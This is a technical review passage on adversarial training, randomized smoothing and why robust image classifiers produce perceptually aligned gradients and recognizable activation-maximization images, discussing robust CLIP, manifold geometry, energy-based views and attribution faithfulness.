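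Adversarial training also introduces a prior, because someone chooses which changes the network should learn to ignore, usually small ones that people don't notice. Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way to impose a human prior on the features a network learns.

It matters whether the prior is applied during training or during the search. Penalizing fine detail during the search can hide patterns that the network uses, which makes it hard to tell how much of the image comes from the network. A prior applied during training changes the network itself, so the search can show what the changed network responds to without suppressing anything. The images are therefore faithful to the adversarially trained network, but not necessarily to one trained in the standard way.

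### Which network do the pictures describe?

A recognizable image from a robust network doesn't explain a standard network. Individual units in two separately trained networks generally don't correspond, so an image of a robust unit doesn't describe any particular unit in the standard network. Class scores do correspond, since both networks have one for "bell pepper", but the two scores can depend on different evidence. In the toy task with ten thousand weak clues, the robust classifier uses only the one strong feature, so even a perfect image of that feature would leave out everything the averaging classifier relies on.

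Something similar seems to happen with photographs. On ImageNet, the robust ResNet-50 was 18 percentage points less accurate than the standard one, so it probably lacks some useful features that the standard network has. The relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues also indicate that standard networks learn useful patterns people can't see. If those patterns are part of the noise, replacing the standard network with a robust one removes what the researcher set out to explain.

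*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) gives more direct evidence. It compares the directions in pixel space that most change the brain responses each network predicts. These directions overlapped considerably among robust models but only modestly between robust and standard ones. Standard models also differed from one another, even though they predicted brain responses well.

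Robust networks are therefore most useful as a comparison that shows what the search can produce, or as the network to deploy from the start if its features need to be easy to inspect. They can't substitute for a standard network already in use.

### Testing recognizability with people

Feather and colleagues optimized images to match the activity a photograph produces in a chosen layer, and they call these images model metamers. They evaluated the metamers with their 16-category recognition test instead of relying on the researchers' own impressions.

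For both ResNet50 and AlexNet, people recognized the metamers of adversarially trained networks much more often than those of standard networks. Control networks trained on photographs with random changes as large as the adversarial ones did not show the same benefit, so the changes have to be the ones that the network currently handles worst.

Smoothing doesn't explain why adversarial training makes metamers easier to recognize either. Penalizing abrupt changes between pixels made a standard AlexNet's metamers more recognizable, but still less so than an adversarially trained AlexNet's metamers generated without the penalty. Several other changes to training did little to make metamers from the last layers more recognizable, including using larger datasets, learning without labels, and altering the training images so that texture no longer indicates the class.

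Adversarial training also made sounds generated from spoken-word recognition networks easier for people to identify, in a test where they chose from 793 words. The benefit was greater when the adversarial changes were made to a simulated output of the inner ear than when they were made to the sound wave. Because these networks process sound, the explanation can't depend entirely on the statistics of natural images.

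People still could not fully recognize metamers made from the late layers of adversarially trained vision networks. The test was also lenient, because people had only 16 choices and could guess correctly from a badly distorted image.

More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognizable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and recognizability correlated at 0.73, but most of this came from the gap between standard and adversarially trained networks. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about the training procedure, rather than robustness itself, makes metamers more recognizable.

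*Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Sandoval-Segura, 2022) supports the same conclusion, citing a 2020 finding by Aggarwal and colleagues that training against a weak attacker can produce perceptually aligned gradients with little or no robustness. The paper also finds perceptually aligned gradients in robust segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, and uses them to fill in missing parts of photographs.

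### Robust CLIP models

More recent work has moved beyond classifiers with a fixed list of classes. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, started from ordinary CLIP models and trained them adversarially for just two passes through ImageNet. One of their two methods needs no labels:

minimize the average of [ max ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖² over all allowed changes δ ]

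Here φ₀(x) is the original model's list of numbers for an image x, and φ is the model being trained. Each pixel value could change by up to 4 brightness steps. The objective trains φ to give a changed image nearly the same numbers that φ₀ gives the unchanged one.

They then searched for images that match a caption, starting from a grey image with slight noise and taking 500 steps. The original CLIP model produced mostly noise, while the robust versions produced recognizable pictures, including famous paintings and public figures. The same contrast appeared when they reconstructed photographs from the models' embeddings, and the robust reconstructions kept small details such as lettering. Changing the random start mostly just shifted the scene slightly or mirrored it.

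The search had one restriction that Croce and colleagues call a regularizer, a maximum distance of 100 from the starting image. The farthest valid image from plain grey is about 194 away, so this limit could affect the result. But the standard model had the same limit and still produced noise, so the limit can't explain the difference.

To measure the quality of the reconstructions, they took 100 photographs and had other models judge how similar each reconstruction was to the original, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. These are the average similarities for three versions of a convolutional CLIP model:

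| Model used for the search | Judged by standard CLIP | Judged by standard DINO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard CLIP | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Robust CLIP, trained without labels | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Robust CLIP, trained with labels | 0.64 | 0.49 |

The standard CLIP model's reconstructions scored almost perfectly on CLIP itself but very low on DINO, a vision transformer trained on images without captions, so most of what the search added was specific to CLIP. The robust models' reconstructions scored fairly high on both standard CLIP and DINO. Standard CLIP evidently responds to recognizable pictures, but it responds more strongly to the noise in its own reconstructions.

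The architecture left visible traces even after adversarial training. Images from a robust DINO model often had a pattern of squares, which Croce and colleagues attribute to the large patches into which a transformer divides the image. The convolutional robust CLIP models didn't produce this pattern. Patches should put this kind of repeating pattern into the gradient, so the squares support the view that adversarial training leaves the architecture's contribution to the gradient in place while making the rest meaningful.

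Random transformations during the search also helped. When the team optimized 32 randomly transformed copies of each image together, even the standard CLIP model produced interpretable images, but the robust models' images were better and had much less high-frequency noise.

### Larger robust classifiers

Robust networks no longer have to be poor classifiers, so the loss of accuracy is less of an objection than it was in 2019. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four robust ImageNet classifiers. The best, a large transformer called Swin-L, classified 79.7% of unchanged photographs correctly and 62.3% under attacks of up to 4 brightness steps per value. The standard ResNet-50 in the 2019 comparison reached 76.13% on unchanged photographs. A standard Swin-L might still be more accurate than the robust one.

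Their features don't fully match human perception, though. Reznik and colleagues searched for images that two robust networks classify differently with high confidence, for instance one as a lion and the other as a race car. They searched only the pictures that BigGAN can generate, not all possible pixel values, so every image contained something that looked like an object. Sixty people then chose between the two classes.

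The four networks used to make the images each agreed with people in 48.6% to 51.3% of cases. Each image was designed to make two of these networks disagree in a choice between two classes, so exactly one of them could match a person's answer, and the average over the four had to be 50%. A network that shared people's categories could still have done much better at the expense of the others, but none did. The results are easier to interpret for 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these networks were no closer to human judgments.

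This study doesn't show what plain pixel ascent would produce on such large networks, because the generator kept the images natural. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte that optimized pixels directly, using smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. When the search produced images that a standard and a robust network classified differently, people usually agreed with the robust one. When both networks were robust, the search often produced images that people could not recognize. Adversarial training makes such fooling images harder to find by maximizing a single unit, but a search for images on which two robust networks disagree can still find them.

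## Why do the gradients of robust networks look meaningful?

Adversarial training lowers a network's loss on slightly changed photographs. Its objective has no term that rewards recognizable gradients, and it never trains on images as far from photographs as those activation maximization produces. One explanation for the meaningful gradients is that robust training mainly removes sensitivity to changes that never occur in photographs. A competing explanation is that the classifier implicitly models which images are likely, and that robust training improves this model.

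### Three meanings of alignment

Srinivas and colleagues point out that researchers use "perceptually aligned gradients" for three different findings:

- The input gradient for a photograph highlights the regions that matter for the class and leaves out the rest.
- Gradient ascent on a class score produces recognizable images.
- Averaging the gradients for many noisy copies of a photograph, a technique called SmoothGrad, gives a cleaner map than the single gradient.

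A network's gradients could highlight the relevant regions of a photograph even if ascent from noise didn't produce a recognizable image. The map of relevant regions needs only one gradient, taken at a real photograph, while ascent from noise adds up hundreds of gradients taken at images unlike any photograph. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many noisy copies of an image, doesn't require a robust network. This average equals the gradient of the network's average output over the noisy copies, so SmoothGrad shows the gradient of a smoother function than the one the network computes.

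### Sensitivity and the gradient's direction

Srinivas and colleagues begin with the split of the gradient into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. Let g be the input gradient of an output f at a photograph x, let P be the projection onto the tangent space, and let u be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. They define two ratios:

- off-manifold share of the squared gradient = ‖(I − P)g‖² / ‖g‖²
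- off-manifold share of the output change = average of [f(x + (I − P)u) − f(x)]² / average of [f(x + u) − f(x)]²

Their first theorem is that the two ratios become equal as σ approaches zero.

For small noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately g·u. The noise values are independent, so the cross terms in (g·u)² average to zero and leave σ²‖g‖². The off-manifold part of the noise alone changes the output by about g·(I − P)u. This equals ((I − P)g)·u, because a perpendicular projection can move from one side of a dot product to the other. The square of this change averages σ²‖(I − P)g‖². Dividing the two averages cancels σ² and gives the first ratio.

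In the earlier example with three pixels, the gradient was (1, 3, −1) and its off-manifold part was (0, 2, −2). Noise causes a mean squared change of 11σ² in the output, and the off-manifold part of the noise alone causes 8σ². The off-manifold part therefore accounts for 8/11 of both the gradient's squared length and the mean squared change in the output.

The theorem is an identity, so it can't explain why either ratio is small in a robust network. But it turns the question of what gradients look like into one about what the network is sensitive to, and robust training acts directly on sensitivity. For larger noise, the result also depends on how strongly the manifold curves.

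### The gradient of the best possible classifier

Suppose someone knew exactly how likely every image is within each class. For equally common classes, the best possible classifier would then be

p(y = i | x) = p(x | y = i) / Σⱼ p(x | y = j)

This is the Bayes-optimal classifier. The gradient of its log-probability for class i is

∇ log p(x | y = i) − Σⱼ p(y = j | x) · ∇ log p(x | y = j)

Each term ∇ log p(x | y) is called a score, and it points towards images that are more likely within class y.

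Now suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs, and both appear in front of the same variety of backgrounds. Srinivas and colleagues call the animal the signal and the background the distractor, which they define as the part of the image that is statistically independent of the label. The distractor contributes the same amount, d, to every class's score. Because the probabilities p(y = j | x) add up to 1, these contributions cancel in the classifier's gradient, leaving d − d = 0. Replacing a sofa in the background gives another natural photograph, so the change is on-manifold, but the best classifier's gradient has no component in that direction. The remaining on-manifold directions, which change the animal, belong to what Srinivas and colleagues call the signal manifold.

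They hypothesize that gradients look meaningful to people if and only if they lie on this signal manifold. This hypothesis doesn't apply equally well to every dataset. Ordinary MNIST digits have no distractor, because the background is blank. When a dataset has many varied classes, the background usually gives some information about the class, so it belongs to the signal too.

Photographs alone don't determine how the best classifier behaves off the manifold, where every class has zero probability. Srinivas and colleagues therefore assume a slightly blurred version of the data distribution, which gives every image some probability. Their result about Bayes-optimal gradients depends on this assumption.

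### Why an equal penalty has unequal effects

Adversarial training restricts changes in every direction equally, and so does a simpler method that adds a penalty on the squared gradient to the training loss. Neither method includes any information about the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues explain the unequal outcome by splitting the penalized loss:

loss + λ‖g‖² = (loss + λ‖g_on‖²) + λ‖g_off‖²

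Here λ is the strength of the penalty. The network needs on-manifold sensitivity to tell classes apart, so reducing that part of the gradient eventually raises the loss. The off-manifold part adds to the penalty without improving the fit on real photographs, so training can remove it freely.

A linear unit trained on squared error shows how this works when the data vary only slightly in some directions. If w* is the best weight along a direction in which the data have variance v, training minimizes v(w − w*)² + λw², and the solution is

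w = w* · v / (v + λ)

The table gives the share of w* that remains for a direction with a lot of variation and one with very little:

| Penalty λ | Weight kept where v = 1 | Weight kept where v = 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00001 | 100% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.001% |

At the middle setting, the penalty barely affects the strong direction but almost eliminates the faint one, even if the faint one carries useful information. The geometric explanation is therefore compatible with the evidence that standard networks use faint clues, and with the lower accuracy of robust networks.

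Srinivas and colleagues also argue from linear models, in which weight decay keeps the weights within the span of the training data. That argument applies less well to deep networks, where small weights don't guarantee a small input gradient.

### Measuring alignment

To test their account, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 using one of four methods, each at many strengths: a gradient penalty, a penalty on output changes under noise, training on noisy images, or adversarial training. They estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder that compresses each image to 128 numbers. They changed images in random directions by a fixed amount, either within this space or at right angles to it, and measured how much the network's outputs changed.

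Standard networks were more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. As the robustness term grew, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. With still stronger regularization, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply.

The finding about standard networks is stronger than it sounds. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so the off-manifold space has 2,944 dimensions, 23 times as many as the tangent space. If small changes of equal length had equal effects in both spaces, about 96% of the squared gradient would be off-manifold, the same as for a random vector. By this estimate, the standard networks' gradients were even less aligned with the manifold than random vectors. (The digit network of Bordt and colleagues did better than random, so this isn't true of every network.)

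The same arithmetic weakens the result for robust networks. A network must be about 4.8 times as sensitive to on-manifold changes as to off-manifold changes of the same length before half of its squared gradient lies in the tangent space. A network becomes more sensitive on the manifold than off it well before it reaches that ratio.

Measuring whether a gradient looks meaningful required a reference picture. Srinivas and colleagues used the score from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. If D(x, σ) is the model's denoised version of x at noise level σ, the score is

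(D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

They compared this picture with the network's gradient using LPIPS, which measures visual similarity using AlexNet's hidden activations. LPIPS matches human judgments fairly well for ordinary images.

On CIFAR-10, similarity to the score rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. The researchers distinguish three regimes:

- weak robustness, where networks are accurate but still sensitive off the manifold
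- Bayes-aligned robustness, where networks are still accurate and relatively insensitive off the manifold, and gradients look most meaningful
- excessive robustness, where networks have also lost on-manifold sensitivity and much of their accuracy

For ready-made robust ImageNet networks, similarity rose with robustness but did not fall again. The decline did appear when the researchers trained their own networks on ImageNet pictures of 64 × 64 pixels and made some of them excessively robust. A peak at intermediate robustness could also be one reason why Feather and colleagues found only a weak correlation between robustness and recognizability among adversarially trained networks, although their experiment did not test for such a peak.

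Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training makes networks insensitive off the manifold, and that the diffusion score only approximates the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier. The score includes the background, which the best classifier's gradient should leave out. High similarity to the score therefore supports the claim that robust gradients follow the data, but gives little evidence about whether they follow only the signal.

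A smaller experiment compared how sensitive networks are to the informative and uninformative parts of an image. Each image contained a digit and, above or below it, the letter "A", which gave no clue to the class. The researchers added noise to either the digit or the letter. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much greater for an adversarially trained network.

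### Recognizable images without adversarial training

Adversarial training is only one way to get recognizable images from gradient ascent. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, used randomized smoothing, which replaces a network's output at x with its average over noisy copies:

f̂(x) = average of f(x + ε), where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

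Smoothing guarantees that small enough changes to the input can't alter the network's answer. If the smoothed network gives its top class probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the answer stays the same for any change shorter than (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)], where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.05, that distance is 0.73.

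One experiment used a ResNet-50 from earlier work on smoothing, trained on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise and no adversarial examples. The experiment changed a photograph over 300 gradient steps to raise the average logit of a chosen class, keeping the result within a distance of 40 from the original. The smoothed network produced visible features of the class, much as an adversarially trained network did, while a standard network produced grainy versions of the starting photograph. When the starting images were blurry, with the typical colours and layout of a class, the results resembled the class but often lacked overall coherence. For example, a picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

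More smoothing made the images more coherent. With σ = 1.0, the search tended to produce a single object, while with σ = 0.25 it scattered features of the class over the image. Adversarially training the base network as well made little visible difference.

The comparison changes two things at once, because noise was added during both training and the search. Each search step averaged the gradients of 20 noisy copies, and averaging alone can make a gradient less noisy. Using one noisy copy per step instead of 20 gave only slightly less developed images, so averaging within a step isn't essential. But because the random noise changes at each step, it still partly averages out over 300 steps. Running the search on the noise-trained network without added noise would separate the two effects.

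Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, provide further evidence that noise during training matters. They trained three ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, each on images with a different strength of random noise, and generated pictures from each by the same procedure. The classifier trained with the strongest noise produced recognizable cars, birds and ships. The shapes from the one trained with the weakest noise were hard to make out, although all three classifiers were about equally accurate on unchanged images.

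The amount of noise probably explains why Feather and colleagues saw no comparable benefit when they trained networks on random changes as large as the adversarial ones. If the strongest setting used by Zhu and colleagues means a standard deviation of 24 brightness steps, a typical noise pattern has a length of about 5.2, roughly ten times a common radius for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Random noise rarely points in a harmful direction, so it has to be much larger than an adversarial change to have a similar effect.

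Adversarial changes can be very small and still work. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020), Aggarwal and colleagues trained networks against a weak attacker. These networks had aligned gradients but stayed about as accurate as standard ones. This fits the idea that a mild penalty removes off-manifold sensitivity long before it affects what the network needs for classification.

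### Training for aligned gradients

If robust training aligns gradients, aligning gradients might also make a network robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by adding a second term to the usual classification loss:

λ · Σ over classes c of [1 − cos(∇f_c(x), t_c(x))]

The cosine compares the direction of each logit's gradient with a target direction t_c(x). The network saw only unchanged training images.

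The researchers tried several kinds of target. The simplest pointed from the training image towards an arbitrary image of class c or the average image of that class. A more principled target was a diffusion model's score for class c minus its unconditional score. By Bayes' rule, this difference is the gradient of log p(c | x), which is the gradient a Bayes-optimal classifier would have, except that the researchers had to add some noise to the image.

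These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, with attacks of Euclidean length up to 0.5:

| Training | ResNet-18, unchanged | ResNet-18, attacked | Vision transformer, unchanged | Vision transformer, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 80.51% | 0.87% |
| Target: one picture | 79.46% | 46.63% | 78.06% | 15.47% |
| Target: class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 78.98% | 13.73% |
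| Target: diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 85.75% | 61.02% |
| Adversarial training | 86.79% | 60.82% | 72.81% | 42.99% |

Increasing λ made the gradients more aligned and the network more robust. Against attacks of length 1.0, the ResNet-18 trained with diffusion targets was 30.43% accurate, compared with 18.81% for the adversarially trained one. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, training with diffusion targets gave almost 20 percentage points higher accuracy than adversarial training, both with and without attacks.

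Turning a network's gradient towards real differences between images can make the network harder to fool, whatever the gradient's length. A linear unit that separates two classes shows why. Let D be the difference between two images, one from each class, and suppose the boundary lies halfway between the unit's outputs for them. The shortest change that moves either image to the boundary then has length ½·‖D‖·cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and D. If ‖D‖ is 10, that length is 5 when the gradient points straight along D, but only 0.1 when cos θ is 0.02.

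This could also explain why a target as crude as a single picture works so well for the ResNet-18. The result shows that image-like gradient directions help, but not that they must match human perception in detail. Ganz and colleagues also judged alignment by eye, from pictures that a long gradient search produced. Those pictures are poor evidence about what classifiers learn from labels alone, because the gradient targets gave the network extra information about what each class looks like.

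The link is weaker from alignment to robustness than in the other direction, since the networks trained against a weak attacker had aligned gradients but little robustness. Ganz and colleagues show only that training hard for alignment produces a good deal of robustness.

### A classifier as a model of likely images

The rival explanation starts from the fact that softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 73%, and so do logits of 9 and 8. Ordinary training therefore doesn't determine the overall level of the logits, and one can use this level to define how likely the image itself is.

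Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, define

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

where f_y is the logit for class y and Z is an unknown constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by the sum over all classes gives back the usual softmax. For equally common classes, the gradient of a logit is then the score of that class, ∇ log p(x | y). On this reading, maximizing a logit means looking for the image that the network treats as most likely for the class. Noise results when this hidden model is wrong about which images are likely.

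Grathwohl and colleagues trained a network both to classify images and to model their likelihood. At every training step, they used 20 noisy gradient steps to search for images to which the network gave high likelihood, then updated the network to lower the likelihood of those images and raise that of real photographs. The resulting network classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and was much more robust than a standard one, though often less so than adversarially trained networks. Training was unstable, and they often had to restart it.

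They also ran activation maximization on the probability of "car", starting from noise, until it passed 90%. The standard network produced unstructured noise, and an adversarially trained network produced images with some structure that still looked unrealistic. The network trained on likelihood produced images with visible features of cars. This supports the density account, but a more direct explanation is that likelihood training repeatedly ran a search much like activation maximization and penalized the network for what the search found.

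*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged but can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily. An image that maximizes a logit may therefore show something that has no effect on classification. This can't be the whole reason for the noise, because Nguyen and colleagues also got unrecognizable images from AlexNet when they maximized class probabilities, which such a function doesn't affect.

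To test whether a better density model gives better gradients, Srinivas and Fleuret trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100. One version used score matching, which brings the logits' gradients closer to the scores of the real data. Another used the opposite objective, and a third only penalized the gradient's length. They then generated images by gradient ascent from random inputs and had a separate classifier identify the intended class:

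| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The standard network's implicit density was higher for noisy images than for real ones, as the density account requires. Score matching made the generated images smoother and less noisy, and the opposite objective made the gradients noisier. None of the images looked realistic, and a classifier's output doesn't prove that people would recognize them. Surprisingly, the plain gradient penalty beat score matching, although it isn't designed to model density. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that it does so implicitly. The geometric account has a simpler explanation, which is that the same penalty removes off-manifold sensitivity.

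Zhu and colleagues applied the density account to adversarial training. They define the energy of an image for a class as minus the logit, so low energy means high likelihood. The inner step of adversarial training finds high-energy images near a photograph, and the weight update lowers their energy. Over 50 passes of this training through CIFAR-10, they found that the energy around real images became lower and flatter, while in a standard network the lowest energy lay away from the photograph.

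They also got better pictures from a robust network by maximizing the logit instead of the probability, and Kaur and colleagues found the same with smoothed networks. On the density account, logits work better because the gradient of the log-probability subtracts the general score, ∇ log p(x), which contains whatever makes an image look like a photograph, whatever its subject. But Simonyan and colleagues had already found logits better in 2013 and gave a different explanation, that the search can raise a probability by suppressing the other classes. A variant of adversarial training that also optimizes the density raised the Inception Score on CIFAR-10 from 7.50 to 8.80. Yin (2022), in *Generative Robust Classification*, used adversarial training to learn a density for each class directly, and the generated samples resembled the training data more closely than those from an ordinary robust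 classifier.

The two accounts overlap considerably, and the theory behind randomized smoothing doesn't distinguish between them. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) derives a gradient-alignment objective from training on noisy images and presents this as evidence that robust learning has generative properties.

The density and geometric accounts differ most clearly in what they imply about images far from the data. Suppose all images lie along a line, the two classes differ only in their position along it, and slight blurring gives nearby points some probability. Away from the line, the score of each class (the gradient of its log-density) has a component pointing back towards the line. This component is the same for both classes, so it cancels in the gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier. Following that gradient would move an image parallel to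 the line but never closer to it, so any noise in the starting image would remain. The density account could explain how a search removes noise from the starting image, while the geometric account explains only why the search adds little noise.

For single gradients at photographs, the evidence favours the geometric account, because robust networks ignore distractors that a density model would have to include. The robust CLIP model that Croce and colleagues trained without labels in 2025 also supports this account. It produced recognizable images, even though its training only penalized sensitivity and required the model to preserve what it already computed. But one could also read CLIP's match between image and caption as a density, so the result isn't decisive.

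### Are gradients that look good also faithful?

A gradient can look meaningful without showing which parts of an image the network relied on. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) ranked the pixels of each image by the size of their gradient. They then trained one new network on images that kept only the highest-ranked pixels and another on images that kept only the lowest-ranked. If large gradients mark informative pixels, the first network should be more accurate.

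When the datasets kept under 40% of the pixels, classifiers retrained on the pixels where a standard ResNet had its largest gradients were less accurate than those retrained on the pixels where it had its smallest. This held on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet. For adversarially trained ResNets, the pixels with the largest gradients were clearly more informative, and the difference grew with the perturbation radius used in training. However, robust gradients tend to trace the outline of an object, so the pattern of kept pixels may itself reveal the class.

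A second experiment avoids this problem because the informative region is known in advance. Each image had two blocks, one with a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other with a square pattern that was the same for both classes. The digit was randomly placed at the top or bottom. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

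A standard network's gradient marks where the digit is and also where digits appear in other training images, which Shah and colleagues call feature leakage. When they always placed the digit at the top, the standard gradients highlighted only the top block. They also proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer can show leakage on a simplified version of the task. If the informative feature can be in any of five positions, the gradient is equally large at all five and zero at positions that are never informative.

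Such a gradient is still a correct derivative, because adding strokes to the uninformative block could change the network's answer even though that block didn't contribute to the original answer. In activation maximization, following such a gradient tends to add features of the class in many places at once, which may contribute to the scattered patterns in optimized images. Leakage doesn't explain why those patterns are so fine.

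Srinivas and Fleuret found a result that complicates the case for robust gradients. They used the gradients of each of their four networks to choose the least important pixels for the standard network, replaced those pixels with the image's average value, and measured how much accuracy the standard network lost. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalized networks identified unimportant pixels better than the standard network's own gradients did. Another network's gradients can be this useful only if much of what they show is about the photograph, such as where the object is, and not about the network that produced them.
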